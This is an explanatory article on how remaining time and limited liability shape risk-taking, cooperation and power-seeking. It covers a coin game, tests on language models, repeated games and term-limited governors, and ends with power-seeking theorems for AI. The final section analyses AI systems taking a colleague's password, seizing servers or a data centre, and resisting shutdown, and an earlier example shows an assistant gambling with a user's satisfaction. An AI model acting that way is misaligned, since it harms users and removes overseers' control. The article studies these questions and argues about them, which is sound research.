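With a large enough budget, the agent is risk-neutral: it chooses the action with the highest expected reward and ignores how widely the possible rewards vary. A budget that covers the largest possible loss in every remaining step is large enough, because the agent then can't go bankrupt early or leave a debt, so both forces disappear. In the coin game, this condition guarantees that an agent with $30 and three rounds left chooses silver, although silver is already strictly better at $14.

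For caution, the budget must be low and some action must offer a better chance of surviving the next step. Let β be the increase in that chance, ε the immediate reward the agent gives up for it, and v_max and v_min the highest and lowest values of the remaining steps for an agent that survives. The agent chooses the safest action if

β · v_max ≥ ε + (v_max − v_min).

In the coin game with nine rounds left, silver raises the agent's chance of surviving the first round by 1/2 and lowers its immediate reward by 3.50. The other eight rounds are worth between 8 and 8.75, depending on its budget. The left side of the condition is then 4.375 and the right side is 4.25, so the condition holds. With eight rounds left, the left side falls to 3.875 and the condition fails. By this condition, silver becomes strictly better at nine rounds.

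A longer life usually makes this condition easier to meet. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that v_max grows roughly in proportion to the remaining time, while the difference between v_max and v_min need not grow as fast, because an agent with a long life can recover from a low budget. They also prove a version of the result for survival. The agent chooses the action that gives it the best chance of surviving to the end if the increase in that chance, multiplied by its present budget, at least equals the return it gives up when it survives.

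Gambling requires a budget so small that any loss would end the process. The gamble's good outcomes must also be better than those of the alternatives by enough to make up for the budget and future rewards at risk. The last step has no future rewards, so the difference only has to make up for the budget. In the coin game, the good outcomes add 5 to the gold coin's expected reward and 1 to the silver coin's, and the difference of 4 is more than the agent's $1 budget. With three rounds left, this condition fails, although gold is still the better choice.

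An agent with little time left therefore becomes reckless only if its budget is also small compared with its possible losses and a gamble offers a large enough gain. In the last round of the coin game, for example, an agent with $7 should choose gold, but one with $9 should choose silver.

Limited liability also makes money less valuable to a poor agent near its end. Giving another dollar to an agent with $1 and one round left raises its expected final wealth by only 50 cents, from $5.50 to $6, because half the time the agent ends with nothing, with or without the extra dollar.

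### A small test on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were not. The prompt described the game, told each model that it was a rational player who wanted to maximise expected returns, and asked for its first choice.

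| Models | 3 rounds, time to think | 10 rounds, time to think | 3 rounds, told to answer quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | gold | silver | silver |
| Two non-reasoning models | silver | silver | not reported |

The reasoning models' choices matched the theory when the models had time to think. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and leave a thorough experiment for later work.

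The models' explanations are weaker evidence than their choices. For three rounds, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the correct value of $6.875, but Claude reported its choice "after careful calculation" without showing one. For ten rounds, Gemini counted every loss in full, as if the player had to pay its debts. Under that rule silver is better in a game of any length, so Gemini would have chosen it for three rounds too. Gemini switched from gold to silver because it read the rules differently, so the switch doesn't show that it responded correctly to the number of rounds.

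The prompt allowed both readings because it didn't specify what would happen to an unpaid debt. The player would have to "pay up" after a loss, but the game would also stop if the player ran out of money. A better test would specify what happens to the debt and use every game length from one round to ten, with many repetitions. At two, four, six, seven and eight rounds, either coin would be a correct answer.

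Causes other than limited liability could also explain a choice of gold. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine and found that they took risks particularly often when told to maximise rewards or set their own goals. The coin game's prompt also included an instruction to maximise rewards, though it was the same in the three-round and ten-round games.

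The coin game seems to have no published replication. In the closest later experiment, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models played Texas Hold'em poker, and one player's chips were reduced from 1,000 to 500 or 100 while the others kept theirs. Most models became more cautious and entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Rong and colleagues found no general tendency to make a desperate "last stand".

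This is consistent with the coin game, because poker limits a short-stacked player's gains as well as its losses. A player with 100 chips can win at most 100 from each opponent in a hand, but the agent with $1 in the coin game can win $10. The models also had no information about how many hands were left, so the experiment varied resources but not remaining time.

Newer models may be more likely to make the calculation that leads to gold. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models are generally closer to risk-neutral than older ones because they choose the option with the highest expected value more often, although Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. The bets involved no bankruptcy or later rounds, so they don't show whether the models would take advantage of limited liability.

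### When someone else pays the loss

An agent often acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it its task. If the principal has to pay the debts that the agent ignores, the principal will want the agent to choose differently. In the three-round coin game, the agent's best policy raises its own wealth by $5.875 on average. A principal who pays every loss in full gains only 25 cents on average from the same policy, because the agent leaves behind an average debt of $5.625. The principal would gain $3 if the agent always chose silver.

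Jarne Ornia and colleagues also give an example in which the budget is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user ends the conversation when it reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. In the last exchange, with a budget of 10, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Assistant's response | Possible rewards | Expected reward for the assistant | Expected reward for the user |
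|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 8 | 7 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 9 | 4.5 |

The assistant chooses the extreme answer even though the moderate one would be better for the user. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000 doesn't change this, because the assistant still loses only its budget of 10. In the coin game with three rounds left, raising the gold coin's possible loss to $1,000 only reduces the advantage of starting with gold to a tie at $6.50. The larger loss makes a second gamble with $11 unattractive but leaves the first gamble as attractive as before.

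Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding good alternatives instead. They prove that a principal can always steer the agent away from an outcome if one action can lead to it and another action shares no possible outcomes with the first. Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, and neither answer ever does, so the assistant will ask if it receives a bonus of more than 8 when the user is neutral. This prevents the worst outcome, but it gives the user an expected reward of 1, which is less than the extreme answer gives.

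If the assistant can't ask for more detail, the two remaining actions both sometimes satisfy the user, so the theorem no longer applies. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal can't then rule out the worst outcome. But in this example, a bonus of more than 20 for a dissatisfied user would rule it out, because only the moderate answer can leave the user dissatisfied. The bonus is still a bad remedy because it rewards the assistant for an answer that the user dislikes.

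The agent's objective can also include a separate penalty for running out of budget, as in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), where the designer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. If λ is the amount the agent loses when it goes bankrupt, a value above 7 makes an agent with $1 choose silver in its last round.

The same penalty fails for the assistant. With a budget of 10, the moderate answer ends the conversation 10% of the time and the extreme answer only 5%, so the penalty widens the extreme answer's advantage. The assistant keeps choosing the extreme answer until λ passes 160, when it starts asking for more detail. It never chooses the moderate answer, because the penalty is the same for a small excess loss as for a large one.

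The most direct remedy is to count the excess loss in the agent's objective. The moderate answer is then worth 7 to the assistant and the extreme answer 4.5, the same as to the user. For this to work, the principal must measure harm that continues after the agent has stopped and include it in the agent's reward. If the principal can do both, an agent that may run out of resources doesn't need to have limited liability.

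A principal and an agent can also disagree because the principal cares about a longer period, even if the principal never has to pay a debt. Suppose a successor will take over the agent's money after three rounds and play seven more. The principal wants the money to last for all ten rounds and prefers to choose silver first, while an agent that counts only its own three rounds prefers gold. The agent would choose silver if its objective included a terminal value equal to what the successor could achieve with the money.

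A principal can get a similar result by making the agent plan for more steps. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that more extra steps are needed when the agent's current position is more valuable, and fewer when the safer action has a larger survival advantage. In the coin game, an agent with three rounds left would have to plan for nine before silver became strictly better. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer only when it plans for somewhere between 100 and 200 exchanges. Planning that far ahead takes more computation, which may be why its designer chose a shorter period.

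### Hungry animals and the energy-budget rule

Biologists developed a related theory for animals that must find enough food to survive the night. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an experiment in which Caraco and colleagues let birds called yellow-eyed juncos choose between two feeders. One always gave the same number of seeds, and the other gave a varying number with the same average. The juncos preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

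Stephens turned this pattern into the energy-budget rule in 1981. An animal should avoid risk if the steady option gives it enough to survive, and take risks if it doesn't. Suppose a bird has 6 seeds and needs 10 by nightfall. A visit to the steady feeder yields 1 seed, and a visit to the variable feeder yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. The table shows the bird's chance of surviving the night for each first choice of feeder, assuming it follows its best policy afterward.

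| Visits left before nightfall | Steady feeder first | Variable feeder first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

With two or three visits left, the bird should gamble, and with four it should play safe. With one visit it can't reach 10 seeds, and with five it can still reach 10 after one bad visit, so the first choice doesn't matter in either case. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Lim and colleagues make the same point about the classical rule, that an animal should be indifferent to risk when its energy budget is very low or very high.

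The bird and the agent in the coin game both gamble when time and resources are short, but for different reasons. The bird gambles because it would starve if it used the steady feeder. The agent could safely choose silver, but it gambles because it doesn't bear the full loss.

The rule has not described real animals well. Lim and colleagues' review, *On the origin of risk sensitivity*, reports experimental and theoretical challenges to it. They propose a version in which an animal's preference for risk changes smoothly with its energy budget, and argue that this version fits the evidence better. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* concludes that the many experiments on the rule give it only weak support, and examines biological age as another explanation for why animals differ in their preference for risk.

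In a more recent experiment, reported in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats looked for food in places with either steady or variable rewards. When travel between places was short, so that food was easy to get, they spent less time in the variable places. When travel was long and food was harder to get, they spent equal time in both. Their dislike of risk disappeared, which is a change in the direction the rule predicts, but they didn't come to prefer the variable places.

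## Cooperation when the last round is known

For an agent that deals repeatedly with the same partner, reputation is another resource to manage. A supplier that has always delivered good parts wins orders without a new inspection. It can also use up that trust by charging full price for one bad batch. The reputation is worth the extra income it can still bring the supplier, so its value falls as the last order approaches.

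The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player earns in one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the partner follows a rule called grim trigger, under which it cooperates until the player defects and then defects in every later round. If n more rounds follow the present one, a player with a good reputation can earn 3 units in each of them except the last, where it can earn 5 by defecting. A player that has lost its reputation earns 1 in each. A good reputation is therefore worth 2n + 2 units, which is 20 with nine rounds to follow and 4 with one. With none to follow, it is worth nothing. Defecting in the present round adds only 2 units, so the player should cooperate until the last round and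 defect then.

### How a known end unravels cooperation

This plan works because the partner follows a fixed rule. A partner that also plans ahead will see that the player is going to defect in the last round.

Suppose both players know that there are ten rounds. In round 10, defecting earns a player 5 units instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so both players defect. In round 9, they know this will happen whatever they do, so cooperating can't earn them anything later and they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start and earn 10 units each instead of the 30 they would earn by cooperating in every round.

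A longer game doesn't help. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players earn 1,000 units each instead of 3,000. The known end changes what they do in every round, whereas it changed only the last three steps for the agent that chose when to do maintenance.

### When the end is uncertain

Now suppose that after each round, another follows with probability γ, which works as a discount factor in the same way as an agent's chance of survival. If both players follow grim trigger, each expects 3/(1 − γ) units. A player who defects now gets 5 units immediately and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

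γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At γ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting are each worth 6 units. At γ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 8. Two players can therefore sustain cooperation in a game with an expected length of two rounds, but not in one that they know will last 1,000. If they knew that the uncertain game would stop after 1,000 rounds at the latest, they would defect in that round and therefore in every earlier one.

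Even when γ is above 0.5, the players may fail to cooperate, because defecting is still the best reply to a partner who always defects. At γ = 0.75, a player who follows grim trigger gets 12 units if the partner does too and 3 if the partner always defects. A player who always defects gets 8 and 4 against the same partners. Grim trigger therefore does at least as well as always defecting if the probability that the partner follows it is at least 20%. At γ = 0.5, that probability would have to be 100%.

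### What the unravelling argument assumes

The argument for defecting from the first round has five premises:

- The number of rounds is common knowledge: both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.
- The players care only about their own total payoff.
- They take any gain, however small.
- They have no dealings with each other apart from the game.
- It is common knowledge that both players reason in this way.

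*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. A small chance that a contract will be renewed can also be enough. Suppose two firms have a ten-round contract, and each time it ends they renew it for another ten rounds with probability r. A firm that defects in the tenth round gains 2 units but loses 20 units from cooperation in each renewed contract. Cooperation can continue if r is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

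Players may also care about more than their payoffs. If breaking an agreement with a cooperative partner feels as bad to a player as losing 3 units, that player has no reason to defect first, even in the last round. Two such players can cooperate to the end if they know this about each other.

The gain from defecting at the right moment can be tiny compared with the total. Against a partner who follows grim trigger for 1,000 rounds, a player who never defects gets 3,000 units, and the best possible total is 3,002. Radner proposed in 1986 that players may be content to get close to the maximum, an explanation for cooperation that Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) discuss in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players who accept 99.9% of the best total can cooperate throughout this game.

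Other dealings can give the players something to lose after the last round. Suppose that after round 10 they can start a joint project. If both join, each earns 4 units, but a player who joins alone loses 1 unit. They can agree that each will join only if neither has defected. A player who defects in round 10 then gains 2 units but loses the 4 from the project. The threat to stay out is credible because staying out is the best reply to a partner who stays out. In groups, members may be able to expel a defector. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that this option can support cooperation even with a finite number of rounds, although expulsion may also hurt those who remain.

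### A small doubt about the other player

Economists have paid most attention to the premise that both players are known to be rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a small doubt about whether one player is rational can restore cooperation until near the last round.

Let the players be Anna and Ben. Ben believes there is a 10% chance that Anna can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Ben's previous move. Otherwise, she is rational and wants the highest total payoff. Their options with n rounds left are easiest to compare if we measure payoffs relative to the 1 unit per round that mutual defection would give them.

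If Anna defects after Ben has cooperated, she reveals that she isn't a tit-for-tat player. Both players then defect in every remaining round, so she gains at most 4 units.

Ben can cooperate until Anna defects and then defect in every later round. He gains 2 units per round if she plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 unit in total if she doesn't, so he can expect to gain at least 0.2n − 0.9. If he defected in the previous round, he first has to regain her cooperation, but he can still expect to gain at least 0.2(n − 1) − 2.

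If the rational Anna imitates tit-for-tat, her total is never more than 5 units below Ben's, because he can exploit her only once before she responds, so in a long game she shares in his gains. Kreps and colleagues' proof compares these amounts and implies that she should imitate tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain. As long as she does, Ben learns nothing about her type, so his 10% doubt persists.

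For a doubt of q, neither player defects before the last 3 + 6/q rounds. This assumes the players don't settle into one stable pattern of play when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.

| Ben's initial doubt | Final rounds that may include defection | Rounds of certain cooperation in a game of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 937 |
| 5% | 123 | 877 |
| 1% | 603 | 397 |

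The number of final rounds in which players might defect doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game they cooperate almost all the time. In a ten-round game, the formula guarantees cooperation only if the doubt is above 86%. But the formula can overstate how many rounds of defection to expect. Kreps and colleagues give an example with other payoffs in which a player is certain to be facing tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, while the formula allows defection in the last ten.

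Ben can know that Anna is rational and still cooperate if she isn't sure that he knows. She then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he acts as if he were deceived because he also benefits.

Doubts about preferences are less effective at sustaining cooperation. If each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but defecting throughout is also stable. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect in every round.

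Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether participants could build a reputation and how likely participants thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The responses strongly supported the theory.

### Institutions that outlive their members

Members of a firm or club can cooperate even if each of them knows exactly when they will leave. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, explained this with overlapping games, in which old members leave and new ones join while the organisation continues without end.

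For example, a team of four might replace one member each year, so that everyone stays for four years. Each year, a member who works gives up 2 units and provides 1 unit to every member, including themselves. Everyone expects the member in their final year to shirk. If anyone else shirks, all members stop working permanently.

When the other three members work, everyone receives 3 units. Working uses 2 units, so a member in one of the first three years keeps 1 unit, while the member in the final year does not work and keeps all 3. A member who shirks saves the 2 units but loses the 1 unit that their own work would have returned to them.

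| Year in the team | Gain from shirking now | Later benefits lost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | work |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | work |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | work |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | shirk |

Each member earns 6 units over four years, compared with nothing if nobody works. Only the oldest member shirks. Because some members always have years ahead of them, the team never reaches a year in which everyone shirks. If the team had a known closing date, all its members would shirk in the last year, and cooperation would unravel as it does between two players.

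The third column shows the value of a member's reputation, which falls with age. The team can therefore ask the most of its newest member, who would accept a net loss of up to 5 units to stay in good standing. Cremer likewise found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives are long enough and overlap for long enough.

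Newcomers also have to know whether their predecessors kept to the agreement, which they weren't there to see. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001) study this problem of memory and communication in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*. Members may also not believe the threat that work will stop for good. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that a later generation in the same situation as the founders must do as well as the founders did. If members could start again after a breakdown, a third-year member would have less to lose by shirking.

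### Known and random endings in the laboratory

The theory predicts that a known ending reduces cooperation even if the game is no shorter on average. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested this with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew whether each game would last one, two or four rounds. These lengths equal the expected lengths of the random games, so only the type of ending differed.

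The students played for money and had a new partner for each game. Most of the learning happened in the first three games of each type, so the table shows the share who cooperated in the fourth and later games.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| Random, expected two rounds | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Known, four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
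| Random, expected four rounds | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In single-round games, 9 to 10% of students cooperated. In the last round of a game known to have four rounds, 11% cooperated, compared with 35% in the fourth round of a game that might continue. The difference was already present in the first round. An expectation that the random-length games would last longer does not explain it, since 93% of participants in an additional experiment estimated their length correctly or too low.

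Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, for which the formula gives a lowest γ for cooperation of 0.45 and 0.54. When the chance of another round was 1/2, between these two values, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the first set and 3% with the second.

A third of students still cooperated at the start of a four-round game with a known ending, and random endings didn't make most of them cooperate. By strict backward induction, cooperation should have unravelled in the random games too, because everyone knew that the session had to end at some point, but the students evidently didn't reason that far ahead.

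Dal Bó and Fréchette later gave participants more practice, with 23 to 77 games each, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Cooperation fell to low levels with experience when γ was too low to make it stable, and it often failed to develop even when γ was high enough.

### How players learn to defect earlier

In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, players first defected in round 1.5 on average in their first game and in round 5.5 in their last. This is the opposite of what we should see if people learn backward induction from experience, because they should then defect earlier each time they play a game of known length.

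Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants, including this one, and ran a new experiment at New York University. In the new experiment, participants played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. Two players who cooperated earned 51 points each, and two who defected earned 39 each. When only one player defected, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator earned 5 under the harsh payoffs, compared with 63 and 22 under the mild payoffs.

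For each version, Embrey and colleagues calculated how likely a partner must be to follow grim trigger for a player to do better by following it too than by always defecting. The table compares this probability with what participants did.

| Payoffs and length | Probability needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
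| Harsh, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Harsh, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Mild, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Mild, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

A longer game encourages cooperation because the players have more rounds in which to benefit from it, while a player who waits for the partner to defect first still risks only one bad round. Many researchers had instead assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. The two middle rows are evidence against that assumption. The harsh eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward induction as the mild four-round game, but both require the same probability of a cooperative partner to make cooperation worthwhile, and first-round cooperation didn't differ significantly between them.

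As participants gained experience with the mild eight-round game, they cooperated more at the start of each game and less at the end. In early games, many switched repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. In later games, most used a threshold strategy, in which they cooperated until a chosen round or until their partner defected, whichever came first, and then defected for the rest of the game. The share whose play fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last.

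As fewer people defected erratically in the early rounds, the average first defection could move later, as it did in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. But among pairs that cooperated in the first round, it moved earlier. Excluding round 1, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. This is unravelling, but participants needed many games to learn it, whereas the theory assumes they can work it out before the first game.

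To see how cooperation would change with more experience, Embrey and colleagues estimated how each participant learned and simulated many more games. In the mild eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% after long experience, although by the thousandth game only 9% cooperated in round 5. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. An earlier simulation study, Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), also found that partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before dying out.

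Embrey and colleagues then removed the most cooperative participants from the simulation. This sped up the unravelling, but apparently only a little. The result gives some support to Kreps and colleagues' explanation, in which a few committed cooperators make it worthwhile for others to cooperate, but suggests that the payoffs matter more.

### Governors who cannot stand again

Outside the laboratory, term limits give some politicians a known last round. A governor who wants to be re-elected has more reason to protect their reputation with voters than one who can't stand again. *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) uses this difference to study US governors from 1950 to 1986. Its statistical model, set out in the slides *Lecture 12 Politicians II*, allows for lasting differences between states and for changes that affect every state in the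 same year.

They found that taxes, spending and other policies changed when a governor couldn't run again, if the governor was a Democrat. State income was also lower during these terms. The dependence on party is a reason for caution, because the incentive to protect a reputation should apply to governors of both parties.

Besley and Case returned to the question in *Political Institutions and Policy Choices* (2002), using data up to the mid-1990s. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) reports that the effect of term limits had gradually disappeared in these data and proposes an explanation. In the early data, most governors who couldn't stand again were in their first term, because their states allowed only one. Many of these states later allowed two. A governor in a final term had then usually won re-election and had four more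 years of experience, so greater competence could make up for the weaker incentive.

Alt and colleagues separated the effect of being able to stand for re-election from the effect of competence. To isolate the incentive, they compared governors in the same term, who had won the same number of elections. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower, under those who could stand again. Among governors who couldn't stand again, those in their second term did better on the same measures than those in their first, which reflects competence. The two effects were of similar size. Voters disagree about whether lower taxes and spending are an improvement, so growth and borrowing costs are better evidence that governors made more effort.

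Studies of other politicians give mixed results. Ferraz and Finan report that Brazilian mayors who could run for re-election were less corrupt on average than those who couldn't. Members of the US Congress who were about to retire voted less often, but researchers disagree about whether they also voted differently.

In the model in Smart and Sturm's *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, a two-term limit can be better for voters than no limit, even though politicians in their second term cannot be re-elected. Smart and Sturm point out that term limits make holding office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their own preferences to win another term. Voters can then identify and remove those they disagree with. A governor in their last term who hopes to enter the Senate still has a reputation to protect, so comparisons based on term limits may underestimate the effect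 of a true last round.

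## Would a short-lived AI seek power or resist shutdown?

A governor in their last term gains little from a good reputation. Similarly, an AI system that stops after one task may gain little from anything it could only use later, such as money, computing power or its own survival. This matters because many researchers expect capable AI systems to pursue these things whatever their final goal.

A program whose goal is to prove a theorem, sell books or fold laundry could often do its job better with more resources, and can't do it at all once someone switches it off. Gaining resources and staying switched on are therefore instrumental goals, which the agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such goals are convergent, meaning that they serve a wide range of final goals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which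 a machine converts the whole planet into computers to prove one mathematical conjecture.

The value of seeking power or resisting shutdown depends on how much time the agent has left. Gaining resources is an investment, so the agent needs enough time to get back what it used to acquire them. Staying switched on protects the rest of the agent's lifetime, so it is worth more when more time remains. As before, the terminal value is zero in the examples unless stated otherwise.

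### Power as an investment

The payback condition applies to gaining power just as it applies to getting a better tool. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit per minute and could stop working to gain one of the following.

| What the agent could gain | Time needed | Output per minute afterwards | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's password | 1 minute | 1.25 | 5 minutes |
| A second server | 30 minutes | 2 | 1 hour |
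| Control of a data centre | 24 hours | 1,000 | 24 hours and 1.4 minutes |

An agent with ten minutes left gains only from the password, while an agent with a week left gains from all three. These figures measure only output, and an agent that also aims to obey the law or respect other people's property may have good reason to refuse all three.

A short life limits how long an agent can spend acquiring power, but it doesn't limit how much harm the acquisition can do. The time limit also matters less as agents become faster. If a more capable agent could take control of the data centre in five minutes, the gains would make up for the time it spent almost immediately, so a ten-minute lifetime would be more than enough.

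### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the general claim into mathematics. Their agent lives forever, moves between a finite number of states and discounts later rewards by γ. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V(s) − r(s)].

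Here r(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting r(s) removes the present reward, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

If each state's reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down and must stay in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of the two rewards.

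A small example shows where remaining time matters. An agent with T steps left can either switch off and receive the "off" state's reward T times, or enter a hallway. One step later, it can move from the hallway into any of n rooms and stay there until the end. The agent knows all the rewards before it chooses. The reward for being off represents how well the agent's objective is met while it is off.

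If the best plan through the hallway yields an average of x per step, the off state is worse with probability x. Averaging over all possible rewards, staying on is the better choice with probability

[1/2 + (T − 1) · n/(n + 1)] / T.

| Steps left | Staying on is better, 2 rooms | Staying on is better, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 65.0% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 66.5% | 98.5% |

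With one step left, the agent can't reach the rooms, so staying on has no general advantage. If the hallway were a row of ten different states, the figure would be 50% for any agent with ten or fewer steps left.

One set of results from Turner and colleagues holds for every discount factor. An action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many reward functions as one that keeps fewer, provided that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. To count reward functions, they start with any one and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. They acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetry these results require. The hallway example lacks it because the agent can switch off at once but needs an extra step to reach a room.

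The broader result about shutdown applies when γ = 1 and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless life, so that only the states it ends up in matter. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on usually lets it end up in many different states, so most reward functions favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

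This theorem concerns average reward over an endless life, which gives no weight to the first ten minutes, so it doesn't describe a program that will stop after ten minutes. It doesn't fully cover patient agents with γ slightly below 1 either. Turner and colleagues prove that an action which gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they leave open whether such actions also tend to be optimal at those values of γ. They conjecture that these patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

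Gaining power can also take an agent off its best route. In one of the paper's examples, one route gives access to three final states and another to only two of them. The first route has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the agent needs it only when the best of the three states is the one the second route can't reach.

The discount factor also affects which kind of power an agent gains. Suppose one position has three possible next states, all leading to the same dead end. Another has two possible next states, each leading to five places where the agent can stay. With random rewards, the two positions have the following power.

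| Position | Power at γ near 0 | Power at γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three next states, one dead end | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Two next states, ten final places | 2/3 | 10/11 |

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that when the discount factor γ is 0 and actions have deterministic results, the action that gains the most power leads to the state with the most possible next states. He suggests that short-sighted agents might therefore tend to accumulate short-term power and far-sighted agents long-term power. When γ = 1, an agent that can stay in its current state can't expect any action to increase its power, because it can already reach every state it could reach after moving.

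### Does a tendency among goals predict behaviour?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that theorems like these don't establish that AI will cause a catastrophe. They prove that power is useful, but an argument for catastrophe also has to show that many AI systems would try to gain permanent control over humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to escape, and far fewer would seek that kind of control, because they also care about fairness and the welfare of others.

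The theorem about shutdown doesn't show that an agent would disempower people either, since an agent could avoid shutdown without doing so. A short life makes the difference between avoiding shutdown and disempowering people larger, because an agent with eight minutes of work left only has to keep people from switching it off during that time.

Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. In the hallway example with 99 rooms and a long life, switching off is best for about one in a hundred sets of rewards, but training doesn't choose rewards at random. His example is a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more criminal sets of values without making him any more likely to hold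 one.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 200 states and the hallway still led to 99 rooms, the best state would have a 200/299, or 67%, chance of being in Dreamland. A long-lived agent would then favour Dreamland under most reward functions.

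If real agents behaved this way, designers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If Dreamland's states were all much the same to them, and they therefore didn't behave this way, the number of states would also be a poor predictor of how they respond to shutdown.

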